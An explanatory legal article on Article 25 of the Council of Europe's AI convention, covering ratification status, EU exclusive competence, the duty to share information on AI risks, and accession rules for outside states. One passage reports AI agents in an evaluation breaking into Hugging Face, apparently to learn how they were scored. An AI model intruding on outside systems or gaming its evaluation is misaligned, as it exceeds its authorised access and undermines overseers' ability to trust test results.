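# International co-operation under the Council of Europe's AI convention: Article 25 and the treaty's global reach

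## The convention and whom it binds today

Article 25 covers international co-operation under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article is intended to get the countries that join the treaty to work together and share what they learn about AI's significant effects, and to bring other countries closer to the treaty. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but in early December 2026 it still lacked the ratifications needed to enter into force, so Article 25 did not yet bind anyone.

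The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union (EU), but its members include all 27 EU countries, along with 19 others such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the convention between June 2022 and March 2024 with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan. The Committee of Ministers, through which the member governments take decisions, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) also published an explanatory report, an official commentary that helps in reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

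### Aim and scope

The Council of Europe (2024) published the convention as number 225 in its treaty series. Under Article 1, the convention aims to ensure that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems are "fully consistent with human ...". The lifecycle runs from a system's design to its retirement and includes data collection, model building, testing, supply and day-to-day operation. The duties fall on each "Party", meaning a state (or the EU) that has consented to be bound and for which the convention is in force.

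According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention applies each Party's existing human rights obligations to AI and was not intended to create new rights. Parties co-operating under it will therefore not all measure AI against the same list of rights. A European Party will apply the European Convention on Human Rights, while a Latin American one may apply the American Convention. Parties also have wide latitude in how they comply. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a law that predates the convention can be enough, and they may scale those measures to the severity and likelihood of harm.

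Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. This excludes simpler software that only executes rules written by people. The drafters took the wording from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had revised in November 2023, because they wanted governments to use the same terms. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems on the EU market, also builds on the OECD definition, so regulators in Oslo and Brussels should mean roughly the same thing by "AI systems".

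Article 3 sets the convention's scope and treats the state and private business differently. Each Party must apply the convention to the use of AI by public authorities, at every level of government, and by private actors working on their behalf. This rule covers, for example, a company that uses AI to screen benefit claims under contract to a ministry. For all other private activity, a Party must address the risks and impacts of AI, but it may choose between applying the convention's own principles and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the duty to address those risks includes co-operating with other Parties, whichever option a Party chooses.

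The convention treats national security and national defence differently. A Party is "not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the Party's own democratic institutions. This exception depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of who carries it out. The convention still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems in so far as their intended use is civilian. Article 3 excludes national defence outright, in language that the drafters borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

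The exemption for research is narrower. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 makes this exemption "without prejudice" to the second paragraph of Article 25, on exchanging information. A laboratory's unreleased system can therefore be outside most of the convention while the provision on exchanging information between governments still covers what researchers learn about its risks. This is probably the most useful clause in the scope article for early warning.

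### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A government that signs the convention shows that it supports the text and intends to consider joining, but it does not yet accept the obligations. To accept them, it must deposit a formal document of ratification, acceptance or approval with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. All three have the same effect. The convention binds nobody until enough signatories have done this.

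Article 30 requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to have consented to be bound before the convention can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth qualifying ratification came on any day in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest date still possible. For a signatory that ratifies later, the same waiting period runs from its own ratification. States that took no part in the negotiations cannot sign and must wait for an invitation to accede after the convention enters into force.

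When the Council of Europe (2026) announced Albania's signature in June 2026, it put the total number of signatories at twenty-one. The dates below come from the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), except for the date of Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification, which is more recent.

| Group | Signatories and dates of signature | Ratified |
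|---|---|---|
| Member states of the Council of Europe (15) | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom (5 September 2024); Montenegro (5 November 2024); Liechtenstein (27 February 2025); Switzerland (27 March 2025); Ukraine (15 May 2025); Bosnia and Herzegovina (9 December 2025); Armenia (27 January 2026); North Macedonia (8 May 2026); Albania (15 June 2026) | Bosnia and Herzegovina (28 October 2026) |
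| Non-member states (5) | Israel, United States (5 September 2024); Canada, Japan (11 February 2025); Uruguay (2 September 2025) | None |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

The EU was the first to ratify the convention, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed five months later, according to the October list in the Council of Europe Treaty Office's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list in *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) has entries up to 9 November, none of which concerns the convention. Reports that the convention entered into force on 1 November 2025, such as an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), are wrong.

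The convention has two of the five consents it needs to enter into force, and at least two of the remaining three must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three required from member states, because it is not itself a member. If the United States, Japan and Canada all ratified, the total would reach five, but the convention would still not enter into force because Bosnia and Herzegovina would be the only member state among them.

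### Why no EU member state has signed

Article 30 opens the convention to France, Germany and the other EU countries, all of which are members of the Council of Europe. Its drafters evidently expected some of them to join, because Article 27 requires Parties that are EU members to apply EU law among themselves on the matters the convention covers. But the EU's own division of powers keeps them from joining.

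In June 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the EU conclude the convention as an "EU only" agreement, arguing that the EU had exclusive competence to do so. Its reasoning, in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), rests on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the EU alone may conclude an international agreement if doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". An agreement can have that effect when EU law already covers most of its subject. The Commission therefore compared the convention with the AI Act. Both apply to public and private actors, both exclude national security, military uses and research, and many of their requirements overlap, including those on transparency, risk assessment and oversight. The AI Act also fully harmonises the rules for AI systems across the EU, which leaves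 member states little room to make different commitments in international agreements.

The other EU institutions agreed. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the 27 member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved the convention on 21 April. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states the Commission's conclusion that only the EU should become a party.

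The ministers based the claim on more than the AI Act, also citing EU legislation on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product liability. This strengthens the argument, because the convention also covers democratic processes and remedies, for which an act about placing AI systems on the market is a less obvious match. To avoid setting a precedent, the ministers also specified that the EU is to reassess the division of powers for any later agreement on AI and any amendment to this one. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the Commission is to take no position on it when representing the EU in the Conference of the Parties, where the Parties will follow up the convention.

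The decision leaves member states only one way to join the convention. If the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state, the Commission should propose that they be allowed to join alongside the EU. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, within the following twelve months, so this route cannot contribute to the first five ratifications.

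The ministers have adopted the EU Monitor memorandum's claim of exclusive competence, so the three required ratifications by Council of Europe member states have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Bosnia and Herzegovina has ratified, and the other two ratifications will most likely have to come from the remaining 14 signatories, several of which are very small states. The EU's ratification covers a market of 27 countries but counts as only one. The Council of the European Union decided that the convention will be implemented within the EU exclusively through the AI Act and other EU legislation.

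### What signatories owe in the meantime

Signing a treaty has some legal effect. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, quotes Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty before it enters into force, provided that its entry into force is "not unduly delayed".

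Of the 21 signatories, 19 are states that have signed but not ratified, so the first of these rules covers them. The second covers Bosnia and Herzegovina. The wording of neither rule covers the EU, because Article 18 refers to states. Any similar duty on the EU would have to rest on general international law.

It is unclear how much the rule demands in practice. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call the interim obligation relatively vague. They find that Article 18 does not define when a state breaches it, and that the legal consequences of a breach are just as unclear. The AI convention adds to the difficulty. Its object is the consistency of AI with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it gives governments so much freedom in how to pursue this that few single acts could plausibly defeat it. A signatory that built an AI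 system to suppress political opposition might come close, but its existing human rights obligations would still be a firmer basis for complaint.

In any case, Article 18 requires restraint from a signatory, not early implementation of the convention. A government that has signed but shares no information about AI risks with the others does not, on any ordinary reading, breach that article.

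## What Article 25 requires of the Parties

Article 25 has three paragraphs, and the first two use "shall", which creates an obligation in a treaty. Under paragraph 1 the Parties "shall co-operate" in realising the convention's purpose, and under paragraph 2 they "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI. Paragraph 3 only encourages Parties to strengthen their co-operation on preventing and mitigating harm. The article also only encourages them to involve companies, researchers and civil society, so a government that excluded all of these groups would not breach it.

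Once the convention is in force, governments will have to tell one another about serious dangers, but Article 25 will do little to make them act together against those dangers.

### The general duty to co-operate

Paragraph 1 lists no acts that a Party must perform, so it is hard to breach. A government that refused all contact with the other Parties over AI would clearly breach it, but one that attended meetings and answered letters while offering little probably would not.

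The treaty does not contain the demanding standard described in the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which says that the Parties owe one another "the greatest measure of assistance". Earlier versions came close. The first draft, which the Council of Europe (2022) prepared in June 2022, had the Parties co-operate "to the fullest extent", and the Council of Europe (2023) kept the phrase in its revision of January 2023. The phrase does not appear in the Council of Europe's working draft of July 2023 or in any later version.

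Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the explanatory report and the published drafts as aids to interpretation. They are a weak basis for restoring a standard that was dropped from the text. The reason it was dropped is unknown because the Council of Europe keeps individual states' negotiating positions confidential.

The commentary on the other two paragraphs is also more ambitious than the treaty. It says that Parties should share the measures they have taken against risks, refers to a "need" to include academics, industry and civil society, and says that co-operation "should aim specifically" at preventing and mitigating harm. This is good evidence of what the drafters hoped for, but it does not oblige Parties to do what the treaty only encourages.

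### The duty to exchange information

The most specific obligation, in paragraph 2, covers "aspects related to artificial intelligence" that may have significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An "aspect" could be a single system or incident, but also a new technique or a weakness common to many models. Because of the word "may", a credible test result can be enough even if nobody has been harmed yet.

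Paragraph 2 covers positive effects as well as negative ones, so Parties can use it to share good practice as well as warnings. For example, a justice ministry could share its finding that an AI translation tool helps defendants to follow their own trials. However, a Party could also report only its successes.

The convention does not define "significant". Article 1 requires Parties to scale their own measures to the severity and probability of harm, and applying the same test here would be sensible. A small chance that a model could disrupt a national election would then be significant, while a chatbot's frequent but trivial mistakes would not. But each Party decides alone whether its information is significant, and the others have not seen that information.

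The effect must also concern human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An effect on one of the three should be enough. The treaty joins them with "and", but Parties would have very little to exchange if an effect on all three were required. The preamble encourages Parties to consider wider risks to health, the environment and employment. Paragraph 2 does not mention these risks, so information about them qualifies only if it also concerns a right, such as the right to life.

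The words "as appropriate" leave the timing, form and level of detail largely to the government that holds the information. The equally authentic French text uses *le cas échéant*, roughly "where the case arises", which suggests less freedom to withhold information once a case has arisen. But the convention usually renders "as appropriate" this way in French, so the difference is only weak evidence of a stricter duty. The general rule that states must perform their treaties in good faith is a stronger limit on this discretion. Under that rule, a government could defend withholding a particular finding but would struggle to defend a policy of never sharing any.

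#### Research and private companies

The duty to share information in paragraph 2 expressly covers risks and effects "that have arisen in research contexts". Article 3(3) preserves this duty for unreleased systems, so a Party may have to share findings from tests on them. The rest of Article 25 and Article 16's risk-management rules do not apply to exempt research.

The text strongly suggests that a Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" for private companies, instead of the convention's own principles, must still share information about them. The choice concerns the obligations in Chapters II to VI, whereas Article 25 is in Chapter VII, and its second paragraph mentions the private sector. The commentary supports this reading. Norway, which according to Stoyanova has opted to apply the convention's principles to companies, would owe the same exchange of information as a Party that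 had not.

The choice may still affect how much information a Party has available to share. Paragraph 2 does not require governments to collect information from companies, and a ministry cannot pass on test results it does not have. Article 16 requires measures under which developers document risks and, where appropriate, test systems before first use. But Article 16 is in Chapter V, so a Party may choose not to apply it to private companies, and it does not cover exempt research. A government that relied on voluntary measures could therefore comply with paragraph 2 while having very little information to share.

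#### National security and defence

The exclusions for national security and defence go further than the research exemption, because Article 3 does not preserve the exchange of information in those two areas. A Party need not share what it learns from AI activities that protect its national security or concern its defence, though it may do so voluntarily.

This is a serious loss because intelligence services are often well placed to detect AI-assisted cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns. The loss is only partial for dual-use systems. If an army found a dangerous flaw in a commercial model that hospitals also used, the army's use would be excluded, but the risk to patients would arguably still fall under paragraph 2. No international body has the power to review a government's claim that a matter concerns only security.

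### How the duty changed in drafting

The successive drafts made the duty to exchange information wider in scope but looser in its demands.

| Version | General co-operation | Exchange of information | Means named for settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | As appropriate, "to the fullest extent" | "On a regular basis", on systems that a Party assesses as posing "significant levels of risk" | Negotiation or other peaceful means, including arbitration or the International Court of Justice by agreement |
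| January 2023 | Unchanged | "On a regular basis", on systems that a Party assesses as posing "a risk" | Unchanged |
| July 2023 | "Shall co-operate" | "As appropriate", on significant positive or negative effects, including those found in research | Unchanged, but still in brackets |
| December 2023 | Unchanged | Same threshold, but for all "aspects related to artificial intelligence" | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
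| Final text, 2024 | Unchanged | Adds effects "in relation to the private sector" | Negotiation or other peaceful means, including through the Conference of the Parties |

Dropping "on a regular basis" probably weakened the article most. Regular exchange requires a timetable, and officials who have to report on a fixed date tend to look for something to report. The July 2023 draft also contained a bracketed proposal that each Party try to avoid domestic rules that hamper co-operation. This could have helped where secrecy laws prevent a regulator from sharing company information abroad, but the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft omitted it.

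The negotiators strengthened the duty in other ways in the last months of negotiation. In December 2023, the article on co-operation did not mention the private sector, the Council of Europe's options for exempting research did not preserve the exchange of information, and the draft had no article on reporting. The negotiators added all three before the CAI approved the text in March 2024. Stoyanova concludes that the drafting lowered the convention's concrete level of protection, partly because the final text regulates companies only indirectly. The provision on exchanging information is a partial exception because it explicitly covers companies.

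### Two test cases

Suppose a company in one Party tests an unreleased model and finds that it can run deception campaigns aimed at individual voters. The company informs its government three weeks before another Party is due to vote.

The government would have a duty to share the finding. The possible effect on democracy is significant, and paragraph 2 covers both research and the private sector. The information is also relevant to the country about to vote, because Article 5 requires that country to seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. The commentary on Article 5 mentions measures against malicious foreign interference in elections. The duty would apply however the first government has chosen to regulate its own companies.

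A Party could not convincingly cite national security here, because the exception covers activities that protect a Party's own security interests, and a company's commercial testing does not do that. The exception could apply if an intelligence service had run the same tests to protect its own country. Voters abroad would face the same danger, but their government might then have no right to be told about it.

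"As appropriate" would let the government decide what to send, so it could describe the signs of such a campaign and withhold the instructions for running one. It would have less freedom over timing, because a warning that arrived after the vote would hardly be "useful". The word "useful" comes close to implying a deadline in urgent cases, but nobody could enforce that deadline within three weeks.

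A real incident is harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the break-in and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The convention was not in force, so Article 25 did not require anyone to share anything.

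If the convention had been in force for the United States, the incident would have met most of the conditions in paragraph 2. It arose from a private company's testing, and it was serious. The link to human rights or democracy is less clear, because the agents attacked a company's computers rather than, say, an electoral register. If they had reached users' personal data, the right to privacy would provide the link. Otherwise, the argument would have to rest on the broader lesson that agents under test can break into outside systems, which might next time belong to a court or a hospital.

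That argument is persuasive because paragraph 2 defines its subject so broadly. But a government that wanted to stay silent could reply that the connection was too remote, and the convention gives no one the power to overrule that government.

### The Conference of the Parties and CDNET

The Conference of the Parties, which consists of the Parties' representatives, will be the main forum for these exchanges. Article 23(2)(d) gives it the task of facilitating the exchange of information on significant legal, policy or technological developments, including for the objectives of Article 25. The Conference may also recommend how to interpret the convention. According to the commentary, such recommendations would not be legally binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference could use a recommendation to explain what "significant" means.

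The Conference is better suited to slow-moving questions than to emergencies. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks, but the convention sets no minimum frequency. Under paragraph 2, however, Parties are to exchange information "between themselves", so one government can contact another without waiting for a meeting.

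Until the Conference exists, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over from the CAI in 2026, acts as the convention's custodian. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) define that role as following and promoting signatures and ratifications. They do not include running the exchanges of information under Article 25. The CDNET tasks closest to that work, both due by 30 June 2027, are a study of trends in AI use that raise human rights issues and an online platform, created with the OECD, for sharing experience with HUDERIA. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

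CDNET's early work matches that mandate. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the agenda of the committee's first meeting, in April 2026, covered ratification progress and several parts of HUDERIA but had no item on Article 25. The committee has also taken some interest in elections. Its chairperson presented the convention and HUDERIA to the World Network of Electoral Justice, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page. The presentation was useful promotion, but it gave governments no channel for warning one another.

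If one Party accused another of withholding information, Article 29 would require them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They could turn to the Conference, but only for non-binding help. Earlier drafts also mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice. Removing them had limited effect, because both had always required the agreement of the Parties concerned, who can still agree to use either.

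### What the article leaves out

Article 25 sets no deadline for sharing information and does not require governments to name a contact point. In the election example, an official with an urgent warning would first have to work out which ministry or regulator abroad should receive it.

The article also has no rules on confidentiality. A government may hesitate to send a company's test results abroad if it does not know who will read them, especially if they could help an attacker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes that countries describe systems, incidents and safeguards in a shared format while still controlling access to personal data and security-sensitive evidence.

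Reporting is another weak point, because Article 24 does not expressly require a Party to say what information it has shared. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and addressed private-sector risks. The commentary treats co-operation as part of addressing those risks, so the Conference could reasonably ask for an account of information sharing when it designs the reporting format. Article 26 may also provide a domestic check. It requires each Party to have an independent mechanism that oversees compliance with the convention's obligations, and it makes no exception for Article 25.

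The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, has much firmer rules on co-operation. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) describes it as one of the efforts on which the AI convention builds, and it had 76 parties at the time. Parties to the Budapest Convention must give one another assistance "to the widest extent possible" in investigating computer crime and collecting electronic evidence. Each must also maintain a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The convention sets out procedures for handling urgent requests, preserving data before someone deletes it and imposing confidentiality, and it states the grounds on which a party may refuse a request.

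The comparison is not entirely fair, because most co-operation under the Budapest Convention begins with a request from investigators who know what they need, while Article 25 also concerns risks that the other government may not know exist. The AI convention's wording on unprompted warnings is stronger. A party to the Budapest Convention "may" forward information that nobody has requested, whereas under Article 25 a Party "shall" exchange it, as appropriate. But the Budapest Convention lets the sender first set conditions of confidentiality, which a recipient that accepts the information must respect, so an official might well find it easier to share information under that optional power than under Article 25's duty.

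### Filling the gaps later

Critics can fairly argue that Article 25 is too weak for its purpose. Each government decides which information is significant, when to share it and with whom, and no one can check what it has kept back. Governments of countries with large AI companies will often have the most to disclose and also the most reason to protect commercial secrets.

Defenders of the convention can reply that it is a framework convention, which sets out broad duties and leaves the detail for later. According to Stoyanova, the Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for considering this form: detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid regulation could obstruct innovation. The convention expressly allows for further instruments on specific issues.

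This reply is more convincing for some gaps than for others. The Conference could draw up a list of contact points and add co-operation to the reporting format without changing the treaty. But it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single Party could block anything that depended on them. Binding deadlines or confidentiality rules would probably need a separate agreement or a protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it. An amendment would be harder still, because every Party would have to accept it.

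The Budapest Convention also weakens the defence. Its parties have since negotiated additional protocols, but the original treaty already included the duty of mutual assistance and the round-the-clock contact points, so a state could not join without accepting them. The Parties to the AI convention will have to agree on any equivalent after joining, when those that would rather not share information can decline.

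## How states outside the treaty are helped and how they join

The second sentence of Article 25(1) encourages Parties to help non-party states act consistently with the convention and become Parties. Like the article's other encouragements, it creates no duty. At first, almost every country will be a non-party state, including Brazil, which took no part in the negotiations, and signatories such as Moldova that are still preparing to ratify.

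### What help could involve

Article 25 encourages Parties to help states outside the treaty, even those with no plan to join. A government could, for example, ask for advice on using AI in its courts. The Council of Europe's explanatory report links help more closely to membership, describing support that guides states towards the convention's principles and "ultimately" encourages them to accede.

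According to the same commentary, this support does "not necessarily imply financial assistance". A Party could instead lend another government an expert, comment on a draft law or train officials to assess AI systems. That may not be enough for poorer countries, because the oversight mechanism that Article 26 requires must have the expertise and resources to do its job, and a country with few AI specialists may need money for salaries more than it needs training. The commentary allows a Party to extend the work of an existing body, such as a data protection authority, which makes the requirement cheaper to meet.

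### Sharing information with non-party states

Article 25(2) encourages Parties to involve non-party states in their exchanges of information "as appropriate". Parties can therefore choose which governments to include and what to tell them. A government outside the convention has no right to a warning, and if it receives one, it has no obligation to give anything in return. Since the article has no confidentiality rules even among Parties, Parties may prefer to share general warnings with outside governments but not detailed test results.

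The Parties have a strong practical reason to include states outside the treaty in their exchanges. The convention binds neither the United States nor China, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, so exchanges confined to the Parties would miss much of what those companies and their governments learn.

In paragraph 136 of the explanatory report, the drafters also "strongly encourage" Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified the treaty to share what they are doing about AI risks. The treaty itself contains no such provision.

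Governments already hold similar exchanges in committee. In November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), Israel told the CAI about its new national AI directorate, and Ukraine described its AI Centre of Excellence. At CDNET's first meeting in April 2026, Canada, Israel and Moldova reported on their progress towards ratification. These updates covered policies and institutions, whereas Article 25(2) is also meant to cover specific risks.

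### Who can sign and who needs an invitation

Article 30(1) opens the convention for signature to the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it. Six of those eleven, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed but can still do so without anyone's permission.

Every other country needs an invitation under Article 31 to join. Observer status on the drafting committee, the CAI, does not change this. Cameroon, Ghana and Ecuador were observers, but the commentary does not list them among the states that took part in the drafting. Ecuador became an observer more than a year after the negotiations ended.

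South Korea did not negotiate the text either, so it would have to go through the following steps:

1. It waits for the convention to enter into force.
2. It makes its interest known. Article 31 sets out no application procedure, but a government would normally write to the Secretary General.
3. The Committee of Ministers consults the Parties and must obtain the consent of every one of them. If there were still only five, these would be the EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina and three others.
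4. The Committee votes on the invitation. This takes a two-thirds majority, or 31 votes if all 46 members take part, and every Party with a seat on the Committee must vote in favour.
5. South Korea completes its domestic procedures and deposits an instrument of accession. It must also declare how it will deal with private companies.
6. The convention enters into force for South Korea after the usual waiting period. If it deposited its instrument on 10 September 2027, the date would be 1 January 2028.

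The EU can veto an invitation at the third step because it is a Party, but it has no vote at the fourth because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 member states can vote at the fourth step, but none of them is a Party, so none has a veto of its own. If all 27 voted against an invitation, the other 19 Council members could not reach the required two-thirds majority.

### The effect of a single veto

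Article 31 sets no criteria for an invitation and does not require a Party to explain a refusal. A Party could object to a country's human rights record or to something unrelated to AI. For example, Bosnia and Herzegovina has never recognised Kosovo as a state and could block Kosovo's accession however good its AI laws were. A Party could also demand a concession in return for its consent. Every state that joins gains a veto over later applicants, so countries that apply early will have fewer governments to persuade.

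The veto reflects a tension in the convention's preamble between creating a "globally applicable" legal framework and extending co-operation to states that "share the same values". These aims conflict when a government that uses AI to monitor its critics wants to join. As a party, it would help interpret the convention and could block any amendment. Excluding it prevents this but leaves its citizens without the convention's safeguards.

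"Globally applicable" is best read to mean that any state could follow the rules, not that any state may join. Article 25 fits this reading because it does not limit assistance to like-minded governments. The Parties could still advise a country on its laws and warn it about dangerous systems even if they refused to admit it.

The test of shared values is also uneven. The Committee of Ministers applied it to non-member states when it admitted them to the negotiations, and those states kept the right to sign whatever their governments did later. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, would need an invitation, which any Party could block.

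#### Accession to the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime shows that a veto of this kind need not keep new countries out of a treaty. Under its Article 37, which sets almost the same conditions, all parties must consent, and the Committee of Ministers must then approve by a two-thirds vote that includes every party with a seat on it. Applicants need the consent of far more governments than under the AI convention, yet Papua New Guinea, Seychelles and Kazakhstan all joined in 2026. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because it leaves out governments that met private resistance or never applied.

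Kazakhstan's accession also suggests that Council of Europe governments do not demand a strong democratic record for every treaty. They may be stricter about the AI convention, because joining it would give a country with a poor record influence over rules meant to restrain governments like its own. Admitting such a country to the Budapest Convention, by contrast, helps police elsewhere obtain evidence from it.

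The Budapest Convention also lets a new member's investigators request evidence from dozens of countries as soon as it joins. A state that joined the AI convention would gain a seat in the Conference of the Parties and a looser claim to information. It might receive some of that information without joining, because Parties may include non-party states in their exchanges. The modest benefits of joining could well limit the convention's growth more than the veto does.

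### The standing of a non-member Party

A non-member state that joined would sit in the Conference of the Parties on the same terms as a European one. But it would have no seat on the Committee of Ministers, which decides on invitations and must approve amendments before the Parties can accept them. Japan, as a Party, could therefore refuse consent to South Korea's accession but could not vote on the invitation, while Türkiye could vote on it as a Council of Europe member, despite not having signed the treaty.

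CDNET also treats non-member states differently from members. Under the Council of Europe's terms of reference for the committee, non-member Parties attend as observers and may vote only on matters concerning a convention they have joined, and only if no body brings together all of that convention's Parties. The Conference will be such a body, so this right would apply only until the Conference is set up.

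Non-member Parties must also help to pay for the Conference. Member states pay collectively through the Council of Europe's ordinary budget, whereas Article 23(7) requires each non-member Party, including the EU, to agree its own contribution with the Committee of Ministers. The convention contains no formula for the amount, so a small country thinking of joining cannot yet know how much it would have to pay. The commentary requires only that non-members contribute "in a fair manner" and allows a Party to pay within the limits of a budget approved by its legislature.

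Article 23(8) allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles on human rights and the rule of law. Similar measures are possible against a non-member Party if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with it on comparable grounds. That Party would have no vote on the Committee's decision. The restriction covers only participation in the Conference's work, so the convention would still bind the Party.

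### The Council of Europe's own outreach

The Council of Europe already works with many governments outside the convention. It does so under mandates from the Committee of Ministers, which include instructions to CDNET to promote signatures and raise awareness of the organisation's standards beyond its member states. This outreach is the organisation's own and does not implement Article 25, which is addressed to Parties and is not yet in force.

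Much of this work consists of training in the HUDERIA risk-assessment method. About 90 people from justice ministries, data protection authorities, ombudsperson institutions, security services and parliaments attended the HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025. The Council of Europe reported that initial feedback was positive and that the method was new to several delegations. It did not break down attendance by country, so it is unclear how many participants, if any, came from outside Europe.

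Ukraine's government has gone beyond training and is trying out HUDERIA with start-ups in a "sandbox", a programme in which companies develop products with guidance from regulators. Ukraine's delegation told the CAI that regulators learn from the sandbox what problems companies face, and that this informs later policy. Ukraine is still only a signatory, so the project is close to the kind of help Article 25 encourages.

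The Council of Europe also lists "South Programme VI" and "African engagement in global AI" as technical co-operation in the menu on its *Meetings of the CDNET* page. The South Programme is a joint effort with the EU in southern Mediterranean countries. In November 2025, the CAI held a hearing on responsible AI in the public sector with experts and policymakers from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. They compared policies and practical problems, and the committee called for continued co-operation with Asia and the Global South.

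Outreach has since become a higher priority. In May 2026 the Committee of Ministers approved a Strategy on External Action, and the first of its three pillars is wider participation in the Council of Europe's legal instruments. But the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) records that the ministers asked for an implementation plan "within the existing budget allocations". In the same decisions, the ministers welcomed the EU's help in encouraging non-European states to join Council of Europe treaties.

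#### Requests for observer status

Observer status lets a country follow CDNET's work without a vote, but gives it no right to join the convention. The Committee of Ministers admitted Ecuador to the CAI as an observer on 24 September 2025, and Ecuador kept that status when CDNET took over. According to the Council of Europe's *Decisions adopted* (2026), the ministers' deputies postponed Brazil's request in February, but CDNET's web page now lists Brazil as an observer, along with Cabo Verde.

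Egypt and South Korea have also applied, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), the official French report of CDNET's April meeting. The Cairo Governorate reported that Egypt expects observer status to increase its role in global discussions. Egypt could also pass on what it learns through the AI training programme it runs with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for partners in Arab and African countries.

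In early December 2026, CDNET's list of observers included neither Egypt nor South Korea. Their requests were probably still pending, although a refusal would also leave the list unchanged. The committee met again on 21–23 October, but the Council of Europe's calendar doesn't include the results. The report on the April meeting took more than seven weeks to appear, so a six-week wait is not unusual.

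#### Has outreach changed anything?

The evidence so far mostly covers the amount of outreach rather than its results. Between the CAI's last meeting in November 2025 and CDNET's first in April 2026, the Council of Europe counted nearly one hundred activities to raise awareness of the convention and promote its signature and ratification. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Armenia signed during those months, but the meeting report does not link either signature to a particular activity. No state outside the Council of Europe has signed since Uruguay did in September 2025.

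Signatures are a poor measure of outreach to most of the world. Brazil, India, Malaysia, South Korea and Tunisia could not have signed after the November hearing, even if it had persuaded them. Changes in their laws would be better evidence, but South Korea had already enacted its AI Act before the hearing.

In April 2026, South Korea and Egypt both told CDNET that countries should align their national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA, and described the convention as a valuable reference for governing AI. These statements are the most promising sign, but they are weak evidence of any change in policy because they express only intent and both governments wanted observer status. Firmer evidence may come from an evaluation of the Council of Europe's AI work, including its effectiveness, which the organisation's Directorate of Internal Oversight launched in 2025.

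## Negotiators and signatories from outside the Council of Europe

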